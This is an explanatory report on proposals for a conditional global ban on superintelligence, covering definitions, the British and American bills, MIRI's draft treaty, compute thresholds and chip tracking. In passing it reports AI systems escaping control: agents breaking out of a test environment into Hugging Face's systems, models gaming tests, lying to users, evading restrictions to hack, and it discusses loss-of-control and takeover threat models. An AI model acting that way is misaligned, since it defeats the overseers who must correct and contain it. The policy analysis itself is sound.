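# Preventing Uncontrolled Superintelligence: What a Worldwide Ban Would Need, How It Would Be Enforced, and What Would Justify Lifting It

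## What a conditional ban on superintelligence is and where the idea came from

A conditional ban on superintelligence is a proposed worldwide prohibition on developing artificial intelligence substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would last until scientists could show that such systems are safe to build. So far the idea exists in open letters, draft treaties and bills. A conditional ban differs from a permanent ban, which would stay in place whatever the evidence, and from a slowdown, under which companies would keep working towards superintelligence, but more slowly.

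Superintelligence (often called ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is still hypothetical. A chess program that beats every human doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at roughly human level across all cognitive tasks, would probably come first.

The debate also depends on two further terms, controllability and alignment, which people often confuse. A system is controllable if humans can reliably correct it, restrict it or shut it down, even if its goals are wrong. A system is aligned if its goals would not lead it to act against human interests, even if nobody could stop it.

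Suppose a future system runs a country's electricity grid. Its designers trained it to minimise reported power cuts, and it has learned that the easiest way to do this is to suppress the reports. The system is misaligned because its goal is bad, but it is controllable because the engineers can override it or switch it off whenever they like. The public's safety then depends on the off switch continuing to work against something much cleverer than the engineers. Now suppose instead that the system's goals are exactly what the public would want, but it runs on so many machines in so many places that no one could turn it off. That system is aligned but not controllable. The public is safe as long as the designers got the goals right, but nobody could correct even a slight mistake.

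### How AI is built

A modern AI model is an enormous collection of numbers called weights or parameters. Engineers set up an automated process, called training, to find these numbers instead of writing them themselves. Training repeatedly runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The long first phase, on very large datasets, is called pre-training, and later runs that adapt the model are called post-training. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference.

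In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a safety problem with large AI models, which have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Nobody can edit those weights by hand to install a chosen goal, or say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. A programmer can inspect and repair the code of ordinary software, but the developer of a trained model mostly has to train it again and look at how it behaves.

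Training takes specialised chips, and the standard unit for counting them is the Nvidia H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations per second at the usual precision. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. A single H100 at full speed would need some 128 years to perform that many operations. Two thousand would need a little over three weeks, or about seven weeks at a more realistic half speed. This is why would-be regulators look at hardware. Thousands of expensive chips are hard to hide, whereas anyone can copy software. MIRI's *Summary* of the same proposal also notes that Nvidia designs most of these chips and TSMC manufactures them, using machines that only ASML makes.

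A ban that counted only chips would leave a gap that grew over time, because better training algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, a training run that takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP today would take about 5 × 10^22 in four years.

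### From an inspectorate to a prohibition

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is an early proposal from OpenAI, a company trying to build superintelligence. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would inspect and audit every AI effort above some threshold of capability or computing resources. They also suggested an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability may grow each year. They did not want a ban, and wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, which might still fail.

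Later the same year Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted the stop that OpenAI's leaders had thought unworkable. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, above which states would prohibit all AI systems, civilian and military. Between that and a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to prove that they follow safety rules. States would report their large concentrations of chips and meet at least once a year to review the cap, because better algorithms would make any fixed number obsolete. The draft goes further than a ban on superintelligence because it also outlaws human-level AI. It would enter into force after only two ratifications. A new international agency would study how to control powerful systems, and the cap could be lifted once the agency had "compelling evidence"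 that it could build and deploy them safely. The agency would therefore judge the success of its own research, which is a possible conflict of interest.

The call for a conditional ban reached a wide public on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) through the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. Hundreds of experts had already signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of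 extinction from AI a global priority, but it did not call for a ban.

Both conditions would have to be met before the ban could be lifted. Scientists might agree that a superintelligence would be safe while the public still refused to have one, perhaps because of jobs. Public enthusiasm without scientific consensus would not be enough either. The thirty-word text has no definition precise enough for a court and does not specify who decides when a consensus exists. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists signatories from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and a more detailed text would probably have lost some of them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.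 That reading is generous, because his requirement would amount to a permanent ban if nobody ever found such measures.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published the detailed treaty text that the Statement lacks. Its authors are Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, and its purpose is to hold off superintelligence until developers can build it without catastrophic risk, possibly for decades. It has four main parts:

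- a governance structure, with a council led by the United States and China and a technical body under it
- controls on AI chips and on the scale of training
- restrictions on research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify
- nonproliferation and enforcement, from export controls up to disrupting a project

Legislators have since taken up the demand. Perrigo (2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The American ban, however, would be permanent, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI*.

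### The argument for a ban

Advocates put the case in various ways. Stripped down, it looks like this:

1. A superintelligence that escaped human control could kill or permanently disempower everyone, and no one could undo that.
2. Nobody can currently show that a superintelligence would be controllable or aligned.
3. One developer, anywhere in the world, is enough to cause the catastrophe.
4. Therefore nobody, anywhere, should develop superintelligence until someone can show that it would be safe.

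The case for a ban also assumes, without stating it, that someone could build superintelligence soon enough to matter. Sceptics dispute this assumption most strongly.

The first premise is that superintelligence differs from other dangers of AI. Scher and colleagues accept that AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons or mass unemployment could be unprecedented disasters, but think humanity would probably survive them. People normally make technologies safe by watching them fail and fixing them, which works only if people survive the failure and still have the power to fix things. The Labour peer Lord Hunt relies on the same point in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, and cites a December 2025 warning from Britain's AI Security Institute about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

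The second premise is only that nobody has demonstrated control, not that control is impossible, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. Scher and colleagues support it by pointing to failures on much easier problems. Users can still bypass models' safeguards with carefully worded inputs, and models exploit loopholes in their tests or lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

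The third premise is why a ban would have to be international. A country that bans a poisonous pesticide makes its own citizens safer whatever its neighbours do, but a country that banned superintelligence alone would only drop out of the race, without protecting its citizens. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years. They also note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the world carried on. If the third premise is true, a ban on superintelligence could not allow even one such exception.

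It also explains why companies that fear the technology build it anyway. Each expects a rival to go ahead regardless. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, which Miotti wrote in September 2026 as head of the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that a coalition of strong countries ban superintelligence at home and make sure that nobody else develops it. He does not want a global regulator. His plan is ambitious, because the coalition would have to prevent development even in countries that never joined.

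### What the sceptics deny

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI, replied to an earlier article by Miotti with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026. He argues that intelligence is not a measurable quantity on which machines could overtake people. He also argues that runaway self-improvement is impossible because real processes hit limits. For example, a programmer can keep making a browser faster, but it will never fetch a page before the user asks for it. Finally, he argues that computers have no goals apart from what people instruct them to do.

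The first objection is more of a problem for defining superintelligence in law than for the claim that it is dangerous. A system that can plan and hack better than any human institution is dangerous even if no one can put a number on its intelligence, but lawmakers need some test to ban it. The browser example shows that improvement has a ceiling, but not how high that ceiling is. The argument requires only that improvement continue well past human level, not that it be unlimited.

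Kaplan's serious point is about goals, and his best evidence for it is an incident that Miotti also cites. In July 2026 OpenAI's software agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Miotti calls the agents rogue. Kaplan, writing the day after the story broke, replies that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and ordered an aggressive hacking exercise, and that the system then finished its task and reported back. If Kaplan's account is right in every detail, it would show that the system had no ambitions of its own. But it would also show a failure of control, because the system pursued its assigned goal by means that its operators had not intended and did not stop in time. Kaplan calls any departure from the user's intentions a "bug". Advocates of a ban could accept that word, because they fear such a bug in a system that nobody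 can switch off.

Another doubt is whether superintelligence can be built at all. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argued in September 2026 that nobody knows how to build it, that it may be impossible, and that enlarging today's language models will not produce it. He also calls the AI companies' experiments reckless. But if he is right, a ban would impose real burdens to prevent something that was not going to happen. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that "Superintelligence is arriving". His claim calls for some caution because he has a product to sell. Rapid progress on tests is a reason to be less confident than Newport, but it does not refute him, because models could keep scoring higher while still lacking something that superintelligence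 requires.

### Is a modest probability enough?

Advocates reply that the danger need not be likely to justify a ban, so their case does not depend on winning any of these disputes. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and that no other field of public safety would tolerate a risk that high. Nuclear plant regulators act on risks that are hundreds of times less likely and threaten far fewer lives.

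It helps to write down what this reply has to establish. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a ban and *q* the probability with one. Let *L* be the loss if catastrophe comes, and *C* everything the ban costs, including benefits that people forgo. The ban is worth having if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

The modest-probability reply supplies *p* and *L*. The estimates of *p* are soft because they are judgements about something that has never happened, and some of them are conditional. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, *given* that AI comes to outperform humans at everything. So most respondents gave less than 10 percent, and a follower of Newport would multiply their estimates by a small chance that such AI arrives at all. The reply still holds at quite low probabilities. Someone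 who thinks there is a one in ten chance that superintelligence gets built, and a one in ten chance that it then kills everyone, is left with a 1 percent chance, or 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. A sceptic who rejects the reply by disputing *p* therefore has to be very sure that the catastrophe won't happen. But at some point the probability gets so small and speculative that the same reasoning would forbid any invention about which somebody can tell a frightening story.

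The reply is weaker on *C*. Kaplan suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and asking which is more plausible, since advanced AI might help against pandemics, asteroids or runaway climate change. If a modest chance of causing extinction is enough to justify forbidding a technology, then a modest chance of preventing extinction seems enough to justify building it, and the same rule supports both conclusions. Advocates can answer that a conditional ban only delays these benefits, whereas extinction would end them permanently, and that MIRI's draft allows specialised systems, such as ones that might design a vaccine. This answer seems right but incomplete, because a safe superintelligence might have saved people who would die during the delay. Deciding whether a ban is justified therefore requires comparing the sizes of the two chances, and showing that one is above zero is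 not enough.

It is weakest on *q*. Even a very high estimate of how dangerous superintelligence is can't settle whether a ban would keep it from being built. A partly effective ban could stop careful developers while a less careful secret project continued, in which case *q* might be no lower than *p*. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders doubted that even worldwide surveillance would be enough to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that governments in their proposed agreement might one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence first against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

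## How the prohibited activity would be defined

To prevent superintelligence, a ban has to forbid something that comes before it and that an inspector can measure. A law against superintelligence alone would be close to useless, because a prosecutor could prove the offence only once the system existed, which would be too late if advocates of a ban are right about the danger.

Traffic law treats alcohol this way. It forbids driving with more than a certain amount of alcohol in the blood, so the police don't have to wait for a drunk driver to crash. The limit is crude, since it catches some people who would have got home safely and misses others who are sober but half asleep. Any stand-in for superintelligence will likewise cover some AI systems that are safe and miss some that are dangerous.

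A law that forbids the steps towards superintelligence would depend less on a definition of superintelligence itself, just as a traffic court can convict a driver who was over the limit without defining good driving. This weakens the objection Raus (2026) makes in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, that there is no technical, scientific or legal definition of when a model has become superintelligent. He is right about the finished system. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the British government, acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about it in a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

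Proposals use three main proxies to define the prohibited activity. The definition in a British bill is based on the harm a system could do to the state, and on the resources, skills and research that lead to such a system. An American bill's definition is based on how a system's abilities compare with those of humans, and the one in MIRI's draft treaty is based on the number of operations used in training.

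### The British bill: harm to the state and its precursors

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to Parliament on 8 September 2026. Miotti's campaign group ControlAI drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It has little chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, proposed by an individual MP rather than the government, and MPs often use such bills to draw attention to an issue (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support the bill, though they were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The text may matter more abroad, because ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries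 on similar bans.

Under the bill, an AI system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes this definition from the bill as Sobel introduced it. The wording matches ControlAI's May draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, except that the draft has "capabilities" instead of "capability". The draft is therefore probably a good guide to the rest of the bill, although ControlAI may have changed other clauses over the summer. The draft lists the relevant authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

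The definition doesn't mention human intelligence, so Kaplan's complaint that nobody can measure intelligence doesn't apply to it. But it also fits some systems that few people would call superintelligent. A program whose only ability was to disable every police radio and military network in the country might qualify. The definition also doesn't require the system to act on its own, so it would cover a system that only followed the instructions of people planning a coup. A rival wording, in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, is narrower on this point, covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

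Proof is a harder problem. Nobody can safely find out whether a system could overpower the army by letting it try. Most of the work in the May draft therefore falls on what ControlAI calls precursors, which come in three groups:

- **Resources** are measurable inputs that are essential for building a superintelligence. The minister in charge would have to put computing power on the list. Suppliers that the minister designates would keep a register of who gets how much of it and for what purpose.
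- **Skills** are abilities that a system can exercise without meaningful human direction. The draft names four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.
- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to reach. The draft names one, automated AI research.

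The rules get stricter down the list. The state would do no more than monitor resources, and the draft sets no FLOP limit. Developers would have to take precautions against improving the four skills, for instance by filtering training data and not rewarding a model for hacking or manipulation. Pursuing an accelerant would be a crime in itself.

A person commits the main offence by intentionally working to develop or facilitate a superintelligence, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. If a company trained a general-purpose model and discovered that it had become much better at breaking into networks, the court would presume a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the company ignored that risk, or carried on where a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. Proof that the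 company skipped a required precaution relevant to the risk would be enough to show this, unless the company produced evidence to the contrary.

A company that took every precaution and was surprised by the result would have a defence. The defence matters because developers can't predict everything a model will learn. The draft also instructs the government to set up a self-reporting scheme, so that companies don't hide accidents for fear of prosecution.

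Deliberately improving a listed skill gets much harsher treatment, because the draft counts it as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. This is a problem because the skills that would help a machine overpower a state are also skills that customers pay for. A security firm might train an autonomous system to find weaknesses in hospital networks with the hospitals' permission, but the system could break in just as well without it. On a plain reading, the firm's engineers could face the same charge as someone who set out to build a superintelligence. An AI that runs an online shop at a profit and hires its own suppliers has at least the beginnings of the listed money-making skill. The draft also counts autonomous vehicles capable of causing physical harm as dangerous technology, which seems to cover a system that designs self-driving cars by itself.

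Raus claims that a broad ban would stop AI models from improving at all. The British draft would come close to doing this for general-purpose models. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding flaws in programs, and the draft requires regulators to demand precautions against this kind of spillover. Regulators must also keep the burden proportionate to the risk, so a hospital's image-recognition software would probably be unaffected. Supporters of a ban would answer that halting general-purpose systems is the purpose of the law. That reply is coherent, but it means the bill would restrict much more than superintelligence.

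The penalties are severe:

- An individual could go to prison for life.
- A company could pay a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, and up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each further day of the offence. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, that comes to £2 billion plus about £2.7 million a day.
- After a conviction the court would have to confiscate the model's weights, the training data, the code and the hardware, and order their destruction unless it needed them as evidence.

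The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. Failing to take the precautions would be a separate offence with a fine that the government would set later, though the penalty clause in the May draft cites the wrong subsection.

Ministers could also order a developer to stop for up to six months, and renew the order, if its system's capabilities came close to a level that threatened national security, even if the developer had committed no offence. This power may be more useful than the criminal law, because ministers wouldn't have to wait for a trial or prove that anyone was at fault.

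The bill's most obvious gap is that it covers work only if a substantial part of it takes place in the United Kingdom. A training run on chips in Texas might still count if a team in London organised it, but a project carried out entirely abroad would not. The bill does apply to the British state's own laboratories, and it would require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

### The American bill: comparison with humans

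Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. Some reports, such as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, treated the announcement as the bill's introduction, but his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called the bill "forthcoming" that day. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Senate version is with the commerce committee and the House version is with the oversight committee. Neither chamber has passed its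 version.

The bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted in September. Its odds have since improved somewhat. HK01 reports that the Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and that the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, urged her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda. But bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could veto any bill that Congress passed.

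The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary released with the announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the definition covered a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, and the later one adds systems capable of destroying it.

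The change matters because, under the earlier wording, a lawyer could have argued that chatbots on sale today match humans at a fairly broad range of tasks, including programming, translation, law exams and medical questions. Under the later wording, a system has to beat humans in most domains. This is still a lower bar than being substantially better at all cognitive tasks, and it doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with. A system could exceed the average adult in most fields while remaining worse than the best specialist in every one. Someone would also have to list the domains before anyone could determine what counts as "most".

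Vagueness matters more in a prohibition than in a milder law. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed S. 2938, an AI testing bill that defines superintelligence in a similar way to the Sanders–Casar bill. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the definition covers systems that operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and might modify themselves to escape human control. If officials applied that definition too broadly, they would require some unnecessary tests, but a similar mistake under the Sanders–Casar bill could send someone to prison.

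The permanent ban also applies to systems that are not superintelligent. HK01 would outlaw any system that can evade shutdown, carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, improve the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or improve itself recursively. The prohibition covers owning and funding such systems as well as developing and deploying them.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Their press release says that in recent months AI models have got round restrictions to hack into computers, created new viruses and automated research into smarter AI. If one such trait is enough, some of today's models would be illegal on the day the law took effect, and a person who had downloaded one might be breaking the law by keeping it. The sponsors can reply that they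 mean to outlaw dangerous abilities wherever they turn up, and that the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of those abilities, so a developer might repair a model instead of deleting it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Reason's objection therefore shows that the bill would ban more than its title suggests, but not that it would end ordinary AI.

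Alongside the permanent ban, the sponsors propose a temporary pause defined by a numerical threshold. It would apply to systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations, a figure that the head of the new department would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy ones that were not yet public. Afterwards, developers would need federal approval. Tying the pause to staffing is a little odd, because a president who disliked the department, and presumably the pause too, would prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

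Company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose the assets involved and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

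A later Congress could repeal the permanent American ban, but no scientific finding would require anyone to reconsider it. The British draft also has no clause for lifting its prohibition.

### Compute thresholds

MIRI's draft treaty (Scher et al.) uses a simpler test. It would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university group or a small company could still work within the limit.

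The chip limit and the training thresholds fit together in a way that a little arithmetic makes clear. At half of an H100's full speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second, sixteen chips manage

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Dividing 10^22 by this rate gives 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. The Strict Threshold is a hundred times higher, so the same chips would need about four years to reach it. The table repeats the calculation for the other figures in the debate and for a company with 10,000 chips.

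| Training compute (FLOP) | What it marks | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's threshold for monitoring | 2 weeks | 33 minutes |
| 10^24 | MIRI's threshold for prohibition | 4 years | 2.3 days |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | 16 years | 9 days |
| 5 × 10^24 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 20 years | 12 days |
| 10^25 | Pause in the Sanders–Casar bill | 40 years | 23 days |
| 10^26 | Mandatory testing in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 400 years | 7½ months |

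The chip limit protects the Strict Threshold fairly well but the lower threshold hardly at all. Every two weeks, someone with 16 chips in a garage could complete a run that required approval, and inspectors would have no reason to visit. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same garage would take years, or about two years with 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs roughly twice as fast on an H100. The limit would fail if a hundred such garages worked together over fast enough connections. Their 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million, could reach the Strict Threshold in two weeks.

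Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. They set the threshold low, at 10^24, because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms to make a model at the threshold more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. Their treaty would forbid anyone to train another DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, models that were near the frontier in 2025 and have been in public use without catastrophe. The American bill's threshold for a pause is ten times higher, so it would still allow developers to train these and other existing models that fall between the two limits.

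The great advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can know before training whether they would break the law. They can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the planned training time, and an inspector can do the same calculation. But under the British and American definitions of dangerous skills, a developer may find out what the model can do only after training it.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that it does not measure what a model is trained to do. A translation model and a hacking model can take the same number of operations to train. If negotiators want to spare large specialised systems, they have to write an exemption and appoint someone to decide which systems qualify, which brings back the judgements about capability that the threshold was supposed to avoid. A small model for designing pathogens might stay below 10^22 FLOP and escape notice, but it would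 not be a superintelligence, so the ban can arguably leave it to other laws.

Someone must also be able to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. The Sanders–Casar bill gives that job to the head of the new department. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require Congress to approve any new definition by joint resolution before it took effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An official can keep up with the technology, but would be deciding every year how much training is a crime. Congress has a better claim to make that decision, but would probably make it late.

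### Fine-tuning and systems made of many models

Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. It takes little compute compared with the original training run, so anyone counting FLOP faces an awkward choice about how to treat it.

OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120B, so anybody with suitable chips can train it further. Suppose someone uses 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the original training compute, to make it better at hacking, which would take sixteen H100s about a week. This run would fall below even MIRI's threshold for monitoring if the law counted only the new operations. If the law counted all the compute ever used to train the model, the total would be above 10^24 FLOP before the work began, and every later change would be illegal, even one that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

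The American pause leans towards the stricter rule, as it would forbid the modification and fine-tuning of any system above 10^25 operations. Read literally, it would prevent a company from retraining a released model that had turned out to help terrorists. Yet it would not cover the hacking version of gpt-oss-120B, because the model is too small, so only the separate ban on dangerous traits could apply. The British draft handles fine-tuning better in principle, because its test is whether a listed skill has materially improved, however little compute that took. But to enforce it, the police would have to find one person with sixteen chips or fewer among everyone who has downloaded the model.

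Developers could also build a system out of many models, none of which exceeds a limit by itself. For example, a company could train a hundred specialist models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and write software to coordinate them. Each run would be below the Strict Threshold, but the total would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP, ninety times the threshold. MIRI's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP would help catch this, because each run would need approval and the authorities would presumably notice a hundred applications from one company. To avoid monitoring altogether, the company would have to keep each run below 10^22 FLOP, and it would then need more than a hundred models to reach a total of 10^24.

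A treaty could close the gap by adding up the compute of all models that work together, but its drafters would have to decide what counts as one system. Even a harmless chatbot that calls a translation program and an image generator combines several models. The British and American definitions avoid this difficulty because they apply to whatever the assembled system can do. Responsibility is less clear when models are combined, because the person who connects them may not have trained any of them, and their developers may not have known what system they would become part of.

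A limit on training, however low, doesn't restrict how many copies of a finished model people run or how long they let it work on a problem. Ten thousand cooperating copies might achieve things that one copy can't, without further training. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, but to detect such coordinated use, inspectors would also need to know what the running models were doing.

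## Finding AI chips and checking what they are used for

A limit on training works only if inspectors know where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for. New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories can make them. Chips already in use are harder to find, especially smuggled ones. Checking what a chip is computing without learning its owner's secrets is harder still, and most of the technology for doing so needs years more work.

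### Following new chips out of the factory

Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon hold much of the rest, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, which summarises Stanford's AI Index for 2026. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, who think the process behind most AI chips runs in two or three plants.

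The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Two or three companies dominate that market. TSMC then joins processors and memory stacks on a single base. *AI chip components documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, treats this step as a possible separate bottleneck. After testing, the chips go into servers, which then go to a data centre.

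Inspectors could count at each of these stages and compare the results. If a chip takes eight memory stacks and a plant has used 800,000 stacks, it should have produced about 100,000 chips, minus rejects. A large shortfall would suggest that some chips had been secretly removed.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would track AI chips from the manufacture of their memory and processors to their installation in a monitored data centre. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting inspectors wait outside former missile plants and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles. But inspectors could leave most of the electronics industry alone, because AI chips are visibly different from phone processors, with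 far more high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

The draft also includes rules to prevent evasion. States would have to announce transfers of chips at least 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that states could not report working chips as scrap. Members could trade chips fairly freely, but exporting manufacturing equipment would need consensus in the council led by the United States and China. Equipment would be more tightly controlled because chips last only a few years, whereas a factory could keep supplying a state long after it had left the agreement.

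China is building its own chip supply chain, which foreign inspectors could enter only with Beijing's consent. Its output is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips this year, against 6.89 million for the United States. Even 62,000 chips are far too many to leave uncounted, so watching TSMC alone would not be enough.

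### The chips already in use

Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* in August 2026 that the world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips. They expected 200 million by the end of 2028, based on Epoch AI's projection that the number doubles roughly every nine months. Stanford's figure of 17.1 million for early 2026 is in H100-equivalents, which adjust for differences in chips' computing power. Google's TPUv7, for instance, performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will pass 40 million H100-equivalents early in 2027.

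Nobody has counted these chips one by one. Epoch AI estimates their number from revenues, prices and reported shipments, and says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. Even a 5 percent error in Stanford's total would come to nearly a million H100-equivalents, so public data can't show that no chips are missing. A treaty body with legal access to the sales records of Nvidia and its competitors would get a much more accurate count.

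Known AI chips are concentrated in a few countries and companies. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including what China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Individual sites are also getting bigger. In another Epoch AI dataset, the largest had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 by the following June. Under an agreement, monitoring a handful of companies could therefore cover most of the world's capacity.

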